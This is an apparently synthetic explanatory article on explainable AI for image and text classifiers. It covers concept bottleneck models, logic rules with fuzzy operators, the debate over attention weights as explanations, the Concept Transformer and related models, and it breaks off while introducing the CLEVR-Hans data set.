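# Combining logic, attention and concepts to explain neural networks

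## Concepts, rules and attention as explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of trained models, mainly neural networks, understandable to people. A neural network turns a photograph into an answer through millions of multiplications and additions, and the intermediate numbers have no labels a person could read. Some methods therefore explain a decision using concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "striped wing". Others produce logical rules or display attention weights, which are numbers in the network that set how much each part of the input counts in the next step of the computation. Since about 2020, several research groups have built systems that combine two or all three of these approaches, because each one alone leaves out something a person would want to know.

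### One photograph explained three ways

Much of this work uses pictures of birds. The data set CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 312 visual attributes such as bill shape and throat colour. Suppose a network has correctly classified one of these photographs as a Painted Bunting, a small North American songbird.

The simplest explanation is a list of concepts, each with a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A made-up example is blue nape 0.95, grey bill 0.9, grey legs 0.8, white belly 0.05. A birdwatcher can check this list against the picture, but she cannot learn from it how the concepts combine, such as whether the blue nape would have been enough or whether it mattered that the belly was not white. In *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023) point out that concept-based methods commonly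 rank concepts by importance, but very few also propose how the network combines them.

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule extracted from a network trained on CUB: a bird is a Painted Bunting if and only if it has a blue nape AND grey legs AND a grey bill. The rule omits the male's red breast and green back, which most people would notice first. It only has to separate the species from the other 199, using the concepts available to the network. The rule describes the classifier and is false as a statement about birds, since female Painted Buntings are green and have no blue nape.

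The rule also doesn't show where in the photograph its terms came from. "Blue nape" is the name of a number that the network may compute from any part of the image. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, explains that attributes and species correlate so strongly in CUB that a throat-colour predictor can satisfy its training objective by using a patch of wing. Part of his remedy was to train the model to look at the right body part, using photographs on which annotators had marked the parts. Marking well under one percent of the training images raised the model's accuracy at locating parts from near chance to roughly three-quarters of what full annotation achieves. Its accuracy at naming species hardly changed, however many images were marked. High accuracy on the task is therefore no evidence that the concepts come from the right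 part of the image.

An attention map shows which parts of an image a network drew information from. *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) displays eight such maps for each of four photographs of this species, because its network runs eight attention computations in parallel. A bright spot over the bird's head shows that the network used information from the head, but the viewer has to guess whether that information was the colour there or the shape of the bill.

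### The concept bottleneck model

Most systems that reason over named concepts start from one design. In the notation of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the model computes

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as an image. The concept encoder $g$ turns it into $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and the task predictor $f$ turns them into the prediction $\hat{y}$. The concept values are called a "bottleneck" because all the information $f$ receives about the image passes through them. Researchers used such models to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks trained straight from pixels to answers soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues revived the approach with a simple method. They take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to $k$ neurons, and add a training penalty whenever those neurons' values differ from human concept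 labels.

They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images while $f$ separately learns to predict classes from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on whatever $g$ outputs, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g(x),\, c\big),$$

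where $L_Y$ measures the error on the class $y$, $L_{C_j}$ the error on the $j$-th concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test photographs, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck cost nothing.

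The joint model may do better on CUB because joint training reshapes the concepts to suit the classification. A value named "blue nape" can then carry other information about the species, a problem called leakage. A model can even assign its concepts wrongly and still answer correctly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

In return, the bottleneck lets users intervene. A user who sees that the model has mistaken the colour of a bill can overwrite that concept value, and $f$ recomputes the prediction. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) writes the predictor's new input as a mixed vector $\{c_S, \hat{c}_{\setminus S}\}$, with true values for the corrected set $S$ and the encoder's predictions for the rest. Correcting only "grey bill" therefore leaves a mistaken "black bill" in place. Koh and colleagues avoided this on CUB by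 correcting whole groups of concepts together, such as all those describing the colour of one part.

In the X-ray experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale of 0 to 3. Independent training gave the best results when every concept had its true value, because $f$ had learned from true values. One joint model, trained with a very small $\lambda$, became slightly less accurate when given true concept values, because its concept neurons no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

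In these tests, a program supplied the true labels instead of a radiologist or birdwatcher, and on CUB those labels were cleaner than any real observer's. Because the annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept 112 attributes, which gives every Painted Bunting, male or female, the same description. They call the resulting gains optimistic. The simulation is still in use, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adds a budget that limits how many concepts a user may correct for one input. An experiment in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) bears directly on rules because it includes models whose concept values can only be 0 or 1, as in ordinary logic. These models leak little and reach high accuracy once a user has corrected most concepts, but they start with much lower accuracy than the paper's leak-reducing models and gain slowly from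 the first few corrections.

The design also needs concept labels for its training data, which are expensive. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods that avoid this expense. They get the concepts from a language model or a list of common English words, then use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to score each image against each concept.

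### Rules with two truth values, and with many

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true (1) or false (0). NOT $a$ is true when $a$ is false, $a$ AND $b$ when both are true, and $a$ OR $b$ when at least one is. A truth table lists every combination of inputs together with the output. Suppose a network assigns a class when exactly one of two concepts is present:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Class |
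|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Turning the table into a formula is mechanical. For each row with output 1, join the concepts with AND and put NOT before any concept that is 0. Then join the resulting clauses with OR:

(NOT concept 1 AND concept 2) OR (concept 1 AND NOT concept 2).

A formula of this shape, an OR of AND-clauses, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each AND-clause gives a local explanation, which covers one kind of input, and the whole formula gives a global explanation of the class. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), which presents a family of networks designed for rule extraction, uses the same example throughout. The example is a good test case because both concepts matter equally, and no ranking of them can show that the second cancels the first.

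The full table becomes impossible with many concepts. The 108 CUB attributes that Barbiero and colleagues kept would need $2^{108}$ rows, a 33-digit number. Their method first drops most of the concepts for each class and then fills in only the rows that occur in the data. Standard algorithms shorten the resulting formula, for example by reducing "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" to "nose". However, the method loses information earlier, when it rounds concept values to 0 or 1. Two inputs with the values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) fall in the same row, even if the network treats them differently.

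Rules can also apply in only one direction. Under the Painted Bunting rule, every member of the class fits the formula and nothing else does. If training penalises only the members a network misses, the formula has to cover all members but may also fit some non-members. Penalising only false positives means the formula has to exclude all non-members, though it may miss some members.

Strict truth values do not suit the way networks learn. Training works by asking how a tiny change in each number would change the error, and a value that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no useful answer. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces the operators with arithmetic. NOT $a$ becomes $1-a$. For AND and OR there are several choices, which agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1 and part ways in between:

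| Version | $a$ AND $b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | Painted Bunting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ | 0.80 |
| Product | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | 0.68 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | $\min(1,\,a+b)$ | 0.65 |

The last column shows the result of applying each AND to the three scores from the concept list, which are 0.95 for the nape, 0.9 for the bill and 0.8 for the legs. The product, for instance, gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684.

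The choice of fuzzy logic matters more as rules get longer. Joining ten concepts at 0.9 each with "and" gives 0.9 under the minimum, about 0.35 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz's version. During training, the minimum corrects only the lowest of the ten values, while the product corrects all of them. Simplifications that are safe in true-or-false logic can also change a rule's value. With "person" at 0.5 and "nose" at 1, the short rule "nose" gives 1, whereas the original two-clause formula gives 0.5 under minimum and maximum.

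### Attention as a weighted average

An attention mechanism takes a set of elements, such as the patches of an image or the words of a sentence, and computes a score $s_n$ for each. In the usual form the score is $s_n = q \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d}$. The vector $q$, the query, stands for what the network is looking for, the vector $k_n$, the key, for what element $n$ has to offer, and $d$ is the length of both vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

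$$a_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

The output is the weighted sum $\sum_n a_n v_n$, where $v_n$, the value, is the information that element $n$ passes on.

For example, three patches of the bunting photograph, one on the head, one on the wing and one on a branch, might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each patch's value is a single number for how blue it is, say 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is about 0.66, most of it from the head. The scores can also be divided by a number called the temperature before taking exponentials. A temperature below 1 shifts weight toward the highest-scoring patch, and one above 1 spreads the weight more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5, the head patch gets 0.87 of the weight.

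An attention map shows the weights $a_n$ over the image. In Ramachandram's model, each map covers 1,024 patches, and each of twelve body parts has its own query and map. Attention can also weight concepts instead of patches. Barbiero and colleagues apply a softmax to the relevance of each concept for each class. They compute relevance from the trained network's connections, so these weights are the same for every photograph, whereas a map over patches changes with each one.

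*Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have read attention scores as a measure of how much each element contributed to the output. The small example shows why others dispute that reading. The wing patch has 24% of the weight but supplies only about 7% of the result because its value is so low.

### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

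Post-hoc methods look for concepts or rules in a trained network. Lee and colleagues describe the main ways of finding concepts. Network dissection measures the overlap between the image regions a unit responds to and the regions that show a known object. A concept activation vector is the direction that separates the network's internal activity on pictures with a concept, such as stripes, from its activity on other pictures. A simple classifier learns this direction. Probing also trains a classifier on the network's activity, usually to detect properties of language such as tense. But a probe may pick up a correlation the network never uses.

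Koh and colleagues found that probes on a network not trained on the concepts got 9% of the CUB concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. A probe also gives no clean way to change one concept inside the network and observe the effect, so its user cannot test whether the concept affects the decision.

Building the explanation into the architecture avoids this, though it can be built in to different degrees. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, the rule is the classifier. Barbiero and colleagues call their network explainable by design because training pushes it towards using few concepts, but the rule is still extracted in a separate step after training, which can introduce errors. The networks in *Logic Explained Networks* can even serve as post-hoc tools. If one is trained on another model's predictions instead of the true labels,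 its rules describe that model.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

When a rule is separate from the network it explains, someone has to check how well the two match and whether the rule is useful.

| Measure | What it captures | Needs human subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy | How well the rule, used alone as a classifier, predicts the true classes | No |
| Fidelity | Share of inputs on which the rule and the network give the same answer | No |
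| Complexity | Number of terms in the rule, written in DNF | No |
| Consistency | How often the same concepts recur in the rules from repeated training runs | No |
| Faithfulness | Degree to which the explanation reflects what the network computes | No, but it needs experiments on the network |
| Plausibility | Degree to which the explanation looks right to a person | Yes, or labels that people made earlier |
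| Effect on a task | Whether people predict the model, catch its errors or decide better with the explanation | Yes |

A rule extracted from a network can be much less accurate than the network and often disagree with it. One network in *Logic Explained Networks* has so few connections that every neuron can be read as a small formula. On intensive-care records, it predicted survival correctly for 77% of patients. The rule extracted from it had an explanation accuracy of 50% and agreed with the network on 52% of patients, so the rule is effectively a different and much worse classifier.

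Explanation accuracy also needs care because it is not on the same scale as ordinary accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues compute it as the F1 score averaged over classes, which combines the share of a rule's matches that are correct with the share of class members it finds. In *Logic Explained Networks*, a decision tree on CUB has a model accuracy of 82% and an explanation accuracy of 89%, although the tree and its rules are the same thing.

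Fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness either. If every bird with a grey bill in a data set also had grey legs, and vice versa, a rule about bills and a rule about legs would agree with the network equally often, even if the network used only one of the two concepts. To find out which one it used, a researcher has to change one concept value at a time and watch the output. Low consistency is a similar warning. On CUB, decision trees from repeated runs scored only 21% for consistency, so the concepts in any one tree depend a good deal on which training photographs were sampled.

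Researchers also use tasks where they know the correct rule in advance, because nobody can write down the one correct rule for a Painted Bunting. MNIST is a large collection of handwritten digits. In its even/odd version, the concepts are the ten digits and the class is "even" or "odd". CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in various sizes, colours and materials. The program that draws each scene also labels every object exactly, and experimenters can define classes by their own rules.

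The even/odd task shows how much a rule's complexity depends on the way it is written. The rule for "even" that Barbiero and colleagues extracted has five clauses, each of which asserts one digit and denies the other nine, for a total of 50 terms. "Zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight" has five terms and gives the same answer whenever exactly one digit is present. Barbiero and colleagues also set nine terms as the most that laypeople can handle, but they took that limit from psychological research on short-term memory, not from studies of people reading such rules. Only an experiment with people can show whether a four-term rule helps them more than a twelve-term one.

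## Attention over concepts: the Concept Transformer

In 2022, Rigotti and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich presented the Concept Transformer, which explains a classification by showing how much attention weight each concept received. Researchers in language processing had been arguing for three years over whether attention weights explain anything, and Rigotti and colleagues designed the model to address the objections.

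### The dispute over attention as explanation

People often explain a prediction by highlighting the words with the most attention weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this is justified, mostly on bidirectional LSTMs. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a last layer turns the average into a prediction. If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

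To check the agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly a tiny change in the word would move the output), and by how far the output moved when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.3. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, attention agreed with gradients at only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

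They then kept each trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes. A few words probably determine the positive predictions there, and moving weight away from them changed the output.

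Jain and Wallace suspected that attention and gradients agreed weakly because of the LSTM, whose vector for "was" can contain information about every other word in the review. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word in isolation, the agreement on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with trained parameters, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and tuned them separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so it is unsurprising that some other weighting gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

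They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight all words equally. On two news-topic tasks the F1 score fell by less than one point, so those tasks reveal nothing about attention. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Retraining.** They trained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely from run to run, which makes the alternatives found by searching less striking.
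- **Transfer.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second complete network to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews it matched the original's F1 score, although its weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.693. Weights from a more extreme adversary were poor guides for the simple network, which scored 0.700 with them.

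So the trained weights do contain information about which words matter, but a network can reach the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether a user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their adversaries are a concern for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. An adversary's success also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the trained adversary to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it failed to produce different weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that anyone who presents attention weights as a model's reasoning has to check them against the model's behaviour.

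Recent papers on images still start from opposite assumptions about attention. In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) call raw attention weights insufficient for a faithful explanation and multiply each weight by its gradient. On five image collections, their faithfulness score was between 0.03 and 0.16, against 0 to 0.05 for a standard way of combining raw attention across layers. The score is a correlation, so even the better method is far from the ideal of 1. In *ASCENT-ViT*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) instead consider attention reliable for scoring the relevance of concepts, because they regard concepts as independent entities shared by many images. Independence is doubtful for CUB, because attributes that correlate with the species also correlate with one another.

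The two papers also concern different uses of attention. Ali and colleagues study attention between patches across many stacked layers, while Sinha and colleagues apply it once, between patches and concepts, just before the output. The Concept Transformer introduced the second use.

### From image patches to class scores

The Concept Transformer replaces the last part of an image classifier. On CUB, the part before it is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and repeatedly passes information between them through attention. It supplies one vector per patch, which the Concept Transformer converts into a query $q_p$. Each concept has a vector of its own, which starts out random and changes during training. From this vector the model computes a key $k_c$ and a value $v_c$. The attention weight $\alpha_{pc}$ between patch $p$ and concept $c$ comes from a softmax of $q_p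 \cdot k_c/\sqrt{d}$ over the concepts. Each patch therefore spreads a total weight of 1 over the concepts, whereas in an ordinary attention map the weights of all the patches sum to 1. The model averages these weights over the $P$ patches and adds up the contributions to each class $i$:

$$\gamma_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \alpha_{pc}, \qquad s_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{ci}.$$

$\beta_{ci}$ is the score class $i$ would have if concept $c$ had all the attention weight. The model computes it from the concept's value vector, so it is the same for every image. The class scores $s_i$ therefore depend on the image only through the attention weights. A softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

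Suppose a model has three concepts (red breast, blue nape and grey bill) and two classes (Painted Bunting and Indigo Bunting, a relative whose male is blue all over), and consider just two patches. The concept weights, in that order, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the head patch and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the breast patch. The second column shows the average weights, and the third and fourth show invented scores.

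| Concept | Average weight $\gamma_c$ | $\beta$ for Painted | $\beta$ for Indigo | Adds to Painted | Adds to Indigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Blue nape | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Grey bill | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The softmax of 3.2 and 1.8 gives Painted Bunting a probability of 80%. Red breast and blue nape have equal weight but move the prediction in opposite directions, so a reader needs the $\beta$ values as well as the weights to understand the prediction.

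Nothing so far ties the vector named "red breast" to red breasts. For that, Rigotti and colleagues use annotations. They build a target table $H$ that states which patches should attend to which concepts, and they train the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \,\lVert A - H \rVert_F^2,$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification error and $A$ is the table of all attention weights. The second term, the explanation loss, is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and the desired weights. With $\lambda = 0$, the model ignores the annotations.

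### What the linear step guarantees

Rigotti and colleagues call the explanations plausible "by construction", because of the annotations, and faithful "by design", because the class scores are linear in the weights. Their proof of faithfulness concerns the class that a concept favours most, meaning the class $i$ with the largest $\beta_{ci}$. If someone sets $\gamma_c$ to zero from outside and leaves the other weights alone, the probability of that class must fall. With $r_j$ for the score that class $j$ gets from all the other concepts, the probability is

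$$\Pr(i) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{(\beta_{cj} - \beta_{ci})\gamma_c + r_j - r_i}}.$$

Every difference $\beta_{cj} - \beta_{ci}$ is negative, so lowering $\gamma_c$ makes each term in the sum larger and the probability smaller. In the example, removing red breast leaves scores of 1.2 and 1.8, and the probability of Painted Bunting drops from 80% to 35%.

This is an advantage over the networks that Jain and Wallace studied. No later layer can cancel or reverse a contribution, and anyone can check the arithmetic. However, the proof is about changing one weight alone, which never happens in the network because its weights always sum to 1. If grey bill disappears from the picture, its weight of 0.2 has to go to other concepts. Setting the weight to zero by hand lowers the probability of Painted Bunting from 80% to 77%, as the proof requires. But if the 0.2 moves to red breast, the probability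 rises to 90%. Rigotti and colleagues also state that a concept's weight and the probability of its favoured class are always positively correlated. Their proof supports this only when the other weights stay fixed, which doesn't happen from one photograph to the next.

Linearity doesn't make the explanation unique either. Weights of 0.1 for red breast, 0 for blue nape and 0.9 for grey bill also give Painted Bunting exactly 80%. Jain and Wallace's search could therefore find alternative weights for the Concept Transformer, as it does for an LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer works better here than it did for LSTMs, since the model's own weights still account for the whole score.

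The experiments also use several attention computations, or heads, in parallel. Each head has its own weights and its own $\beta$ values, and the published code outputs the average weight over the heads. Suppose blue nape adds 4 points per unit of weight to a class's score in one head and subtracts 4 in another. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 then add 1.6 points in total, while weights of 0.2 and 0.6 subtract 1.6. The average weight is 0.4 in both cases. The guarantee holds for the weights within each head, but averaging them over heads can hide their effect on the class's score.

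The largest gap is in the layers below the Concept Transformer, where the vision transformer mixes information from the rest of the image into each patch's vector. A breast patch can therefore attend to "red breast" because of something on the head or in the background. Jain and Wallace attributed the poor results of LSTMs to this kind of mixing, and they got better results with an encoder that did not mix words. The proof also holds for any concept vectors, including those of a model trained with $\lambda = 0$, whose concept names are attached to arbitrary directions. It shows that the number called "red breast" affected the score, but experiments are needed to test whether that number detects red breasts.

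### Results with and without the explanation loss

On the even/odd version of MNIST, each image counts as a single patch. With 7,000 training images, the model reached 99% accuracy with or without the explanation loss. With 100 to 500 images, the loss improved accuracy by around five percentage points. The attention weights also make some errors easy to understand. For example, the model classified one sloppily written 8 as odd, and it had put more attention on "9" than on "8".

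The effect on CUB was much larger. The model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly without the explanation loss and 88.0% with it. (The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2%, but these figures differ by 11.1 points.) The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached 86.5%. The loss gives the model information about where the body parts are, which the other version never receives, so the gain shows that the extra labels help, but not that explaining a decision improves it.

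A third data set, aPY, separates the two effects. It contains 14,350 cropped pictures of everyday objects in 32 classes, with attributes such as "wheel" and "snout" that apply to the whole object. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 cut the average squared error of the concept weights from 0.246 to 0.060, but accuracy was 61.2% at both values. The proof of faithfulness covers both models, although the concepts of one match the annotations much better.

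To test whether the attended patches matter, Rigotti and colleagues rebuilt CUB photographs patch by patch, starting with the patches that gave the most weight to any one concept. The share of birds recognised reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. The highly weighted patches are clearly useful for recognition. But random order is a weak baseline, since a ranking that merely put the bird ahead of the background would beat it too, and the test ignores which concept each patch attended to. More specific evidence comes from one photograph edited to change red to blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the predicted species changed from a cardinal to an Indigo Bunting.

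The original paper has no results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 broader super-classes. Hong et al. (2024), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, later tested a successor on CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet and claimed higher accuracy than every baseline. In the supplement, which covers the super-class task, they state that the new models always outperformed Concept Transformers.

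### Concepts at several scales

A vision transformer cuts every image into patches of one fixed size, but concepts vary in size, so ASCENT-ViT adds a second, convolutional network that produces maps of the image at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of its resolution. For each patch, the model samples these maps at a few positions that it learns to choose and adds the result to the patch's vector. The resulting vectors then go into the same kind of concept attention as before, with the same linear class scores and a similar explanation loss.

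Sinha and colleagues measured localization by the pixel true-positive rate, the percentage of annotated concept pixels that the model identifies. They compared their model with concept attention alone, which they treat as equivalent to the Concept Transformer. AWA2 is a dataset of animal photographs, and Swin is a vision transformer that already processes images at several scales.

| Vision transformer | CUB, concept attention alone | CUB, ASCENT-ViT | AWA2, concept attention alone | AWA2, ASCENT-ViT |
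|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 82.3% | 83.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| ViT-Large | 83.6% | 87.2% | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 82.3% | 83.4% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

The gains are clear for ViT-Large and small elsewhere. With ViT-Large, accuracy at identifying species rose from 86.3% to 87.3%. On kidney scans, where small cysts make scale important, the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 94.3% to 95.8%, but each figure varied by about two points between training runs.

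A true-positive rate also doesn't penalize marking too much, so a map that covered the whole photograph would score 100%. Since the training loss pulls attention towards the same kind of annotation that the test uses, a high score shows plausibility, meaning agreement with the annotators. This design also makes it harder to tell what each patch's vector contains, because the vector now also includes samples from other places and scales.

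### One body part for each concept

The part-factorized model that Ramachandram published in June 2026 restricts what each concept can read. Each of its twelve part queries scores every patch, and the score of patch $n$ for part $p$ is

$$s_{pn} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}} + \log g_n - \frac{\lVert \phi_n - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Here $g_n$ is the model's estimate of whether the patch lies on the bird, so background patches get very low scores. The last term lowers the score of patches whose position $\phi_n$ is far from $\mu_p$, the part's usual place in a photograph, and $\sigma_p$ sets how quickly the score drops with distance. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the part's token is a single vector, the weighted average of the patch values.

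A fixed table then assigns 293 of the 312 CUB attributes to a part. The model computes the concept "black wing" from the wing token alone, so changing the beak token cannot affect it, regardless of training. The other 19 attributes describe size and overall shape and use a token for the whole bird. Each concept gets its own value between 0 and 1. Unlike in the Concept Transformer, these values don't have to add up to a fixed total. A linear classifier then combines them.

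This rule controls which token a concept uses, but the wing token might still come from the tail. To check, Ramachandram measured how often the patch with the most attention was within one patch of the point annotators marked for that part.

| Training images with marked parts | Attention on the correct part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
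| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

All four models assign concepts to parts in the same strict way. In the first, that assignment is nearly meaningless, because the token named "wing" rarely comes from the wing. The marked images fix most of this by pulling the centre of each attention map towards the annotated point. Automatically discovered marks worked much less well than human ones, reaching 21.4% at best, partly because some of the discovered "parts" were branches or fences. Even with every image marked, the attention peak misses the correct part about three times in ten. The patch vectors again come from a vision transformer, so a peak in the right place doesn't prove that the information came from there.

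Good localization also didn't stop the concept values from carrying extra information. Ramachandram compared joint with sequential training and found that the joint model named 89.0% of species correctly, against 77.1% for the sequential one. When he corrupted half of the concept values at random, the sequential model lost nearly all its accuracy, as expected of a classifier that depends on those concepts, but the joint model's accuracy hardly changed. Ramachandram attributes this to the joint model leaking information through the exact size of each value. The joint model still had better attention maps, with 70.8% on the correct part against 64.2% for the sequential model.

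## Attention to objects and corrections stated as rules

One list of concepts per image is enough for a photograph of a single bird, but it can't show which concepts belong to which object when there are several. The list "grey, red, cube, cylinder" fits both a grey cube with a red cylinder and a red cube with a grey cylinder. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, therefore gave each object its own list. Their model uses attention to find the objects, and a user can correct it with rules such as "the colour grey should never matter".

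### Slots that compete for the image

The model finds objects by slot attention, a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts with a fixed number of vectors, the slots, which contain random values. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors. Each slot supplies a query and each grid location $n$ a key and a value $v_n$, which gives a score $s_{nk}$ for every location and slot $k$. The model then computes

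$$a_{nk} = \frac{e^{s_{nk}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{nl}}}, \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_n a_{nk} v_n}{\sum_n a_{nk}}.$$

At each location, the weights sum to 1 over the slots, so a slot can gain weight there only if other slots lose it. This competition separates the objects. The average $u_k$ depends most on the locations where slot $k$ has the most weight. A small learned network uses $u_k$ to update the slot, and the computation repeats. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

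Suppose a location on the cube has a score of 2 for the first slot and 0 for the second, while a location on the cylinder has scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The first slot gets 0.88 of the cube's weight and 0.27 of the cylinder's, so about 77% of its update comes from the cube. The second slot gets 86% of its update from the cylinder. In the next round, the first slot resembles the cube more closely and gets more of its weight.

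Another network, shared by all slots, predicts the shape, size, colour, material and position of the object in each slot, and whether the slot holds an object at all. Because the slots start out random, any of them could end up with a given object, so during training an algorithm pairs predicted objects with real ones to make the total error as small as possible. Locatello and colleagues trained this version on CLEVR scenes without showing it the objects' outlines. Its attention maps still matched the outlines with a score of 78%, where 0 is a random grouping and 100% a perfect one. They added that more work is needed to find out whether such attention weights help to explain a network's overall predictions.

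### From a table of objects to a class

After slot attention, the scene is a table with one row per slot. For example:

| Slot | Shape | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | Large | Grey | Rubber |
| 2 | Cylinder | Large | Red | Metal |
| 3 | Sphere | Small | Blue | Rubber |

Stammer and colleagues round each object's predicted shape, size and colour to the most likely value, so the exact probabilities cannot carry extra information. A Set Transformer then classifies the table, using attention to pass information between the rows and pooling the result in a way that does not depend on their order. "A large cube and a large cylinder" therefore means the same thing whichever slots hold the two objects.

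The Set Transformer is an ordinary neural network, and its decision is not a readable rule. To explain it, Stammer and colleagues use integrated gradients, which score each table entry $z_j$ for its effect on the output $g$:

$$IG_j(z) = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The method starts from a table of zeros, increases all the entries together, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each entry along the way. The user sees the entries with positive scores and the attention maps of their slots.

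These scores contain less information than a logical rule. An absent attribute has $z_j = 0$ and therefore a score of 0, so the explanation can never include "NOT metal". The scores also cannot distinguish AND from OR. If two entries $a$ and $b$ are both 1, each gets a score of 0.5 whether the network computes their product or the fuzzy OR, $a+b-ab$.

### An error that a map cannot show

To test corrections, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, whose name recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioners. The smaller version has three classes:

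| Class | True rule | Regularity in training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | Cube of any colour |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | Sphere of metal or rubber |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None | Same as in training |

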